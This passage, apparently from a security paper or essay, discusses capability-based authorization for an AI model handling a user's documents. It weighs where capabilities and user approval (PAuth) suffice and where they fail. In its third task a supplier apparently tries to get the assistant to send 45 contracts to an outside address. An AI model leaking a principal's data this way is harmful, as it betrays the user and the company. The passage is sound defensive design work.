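In the first two tasks, Ana has already decided what the assistant needs. She selected a document and, in the second, also named a recipient, so the program around the model can turn her choices into a capability without asking her anything. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which dragging a file onto an upload button authorized only that upload. The capability argument is right for such tasks, and the objection that somebody must decide is weak.

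Even there, capabilities don't remove the need to check Ana's rights. The screen where she selected 7412 has to show only documents she may read. Otherwise, she could select one she may not read and give the assistant a working reference to it. The company has to check its existing permissions when it issues a capability, and should let each capability expire when the permission behind it does.

In the third task, the assistant needs all 45 contracts and an outside address, so a capability for each gives it everything the supplier is after. PAuth asks Ana to approve the letter because a model wrote the text, but it would do the same for a legitimate letter, and she may approve a page of figures without checking each one. The company could have the assistant give the comparison only to Ana, and she could write the letter herself. Or a second run of the assistant, which has never seen the contracts,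 could draft the letter from points she selects.
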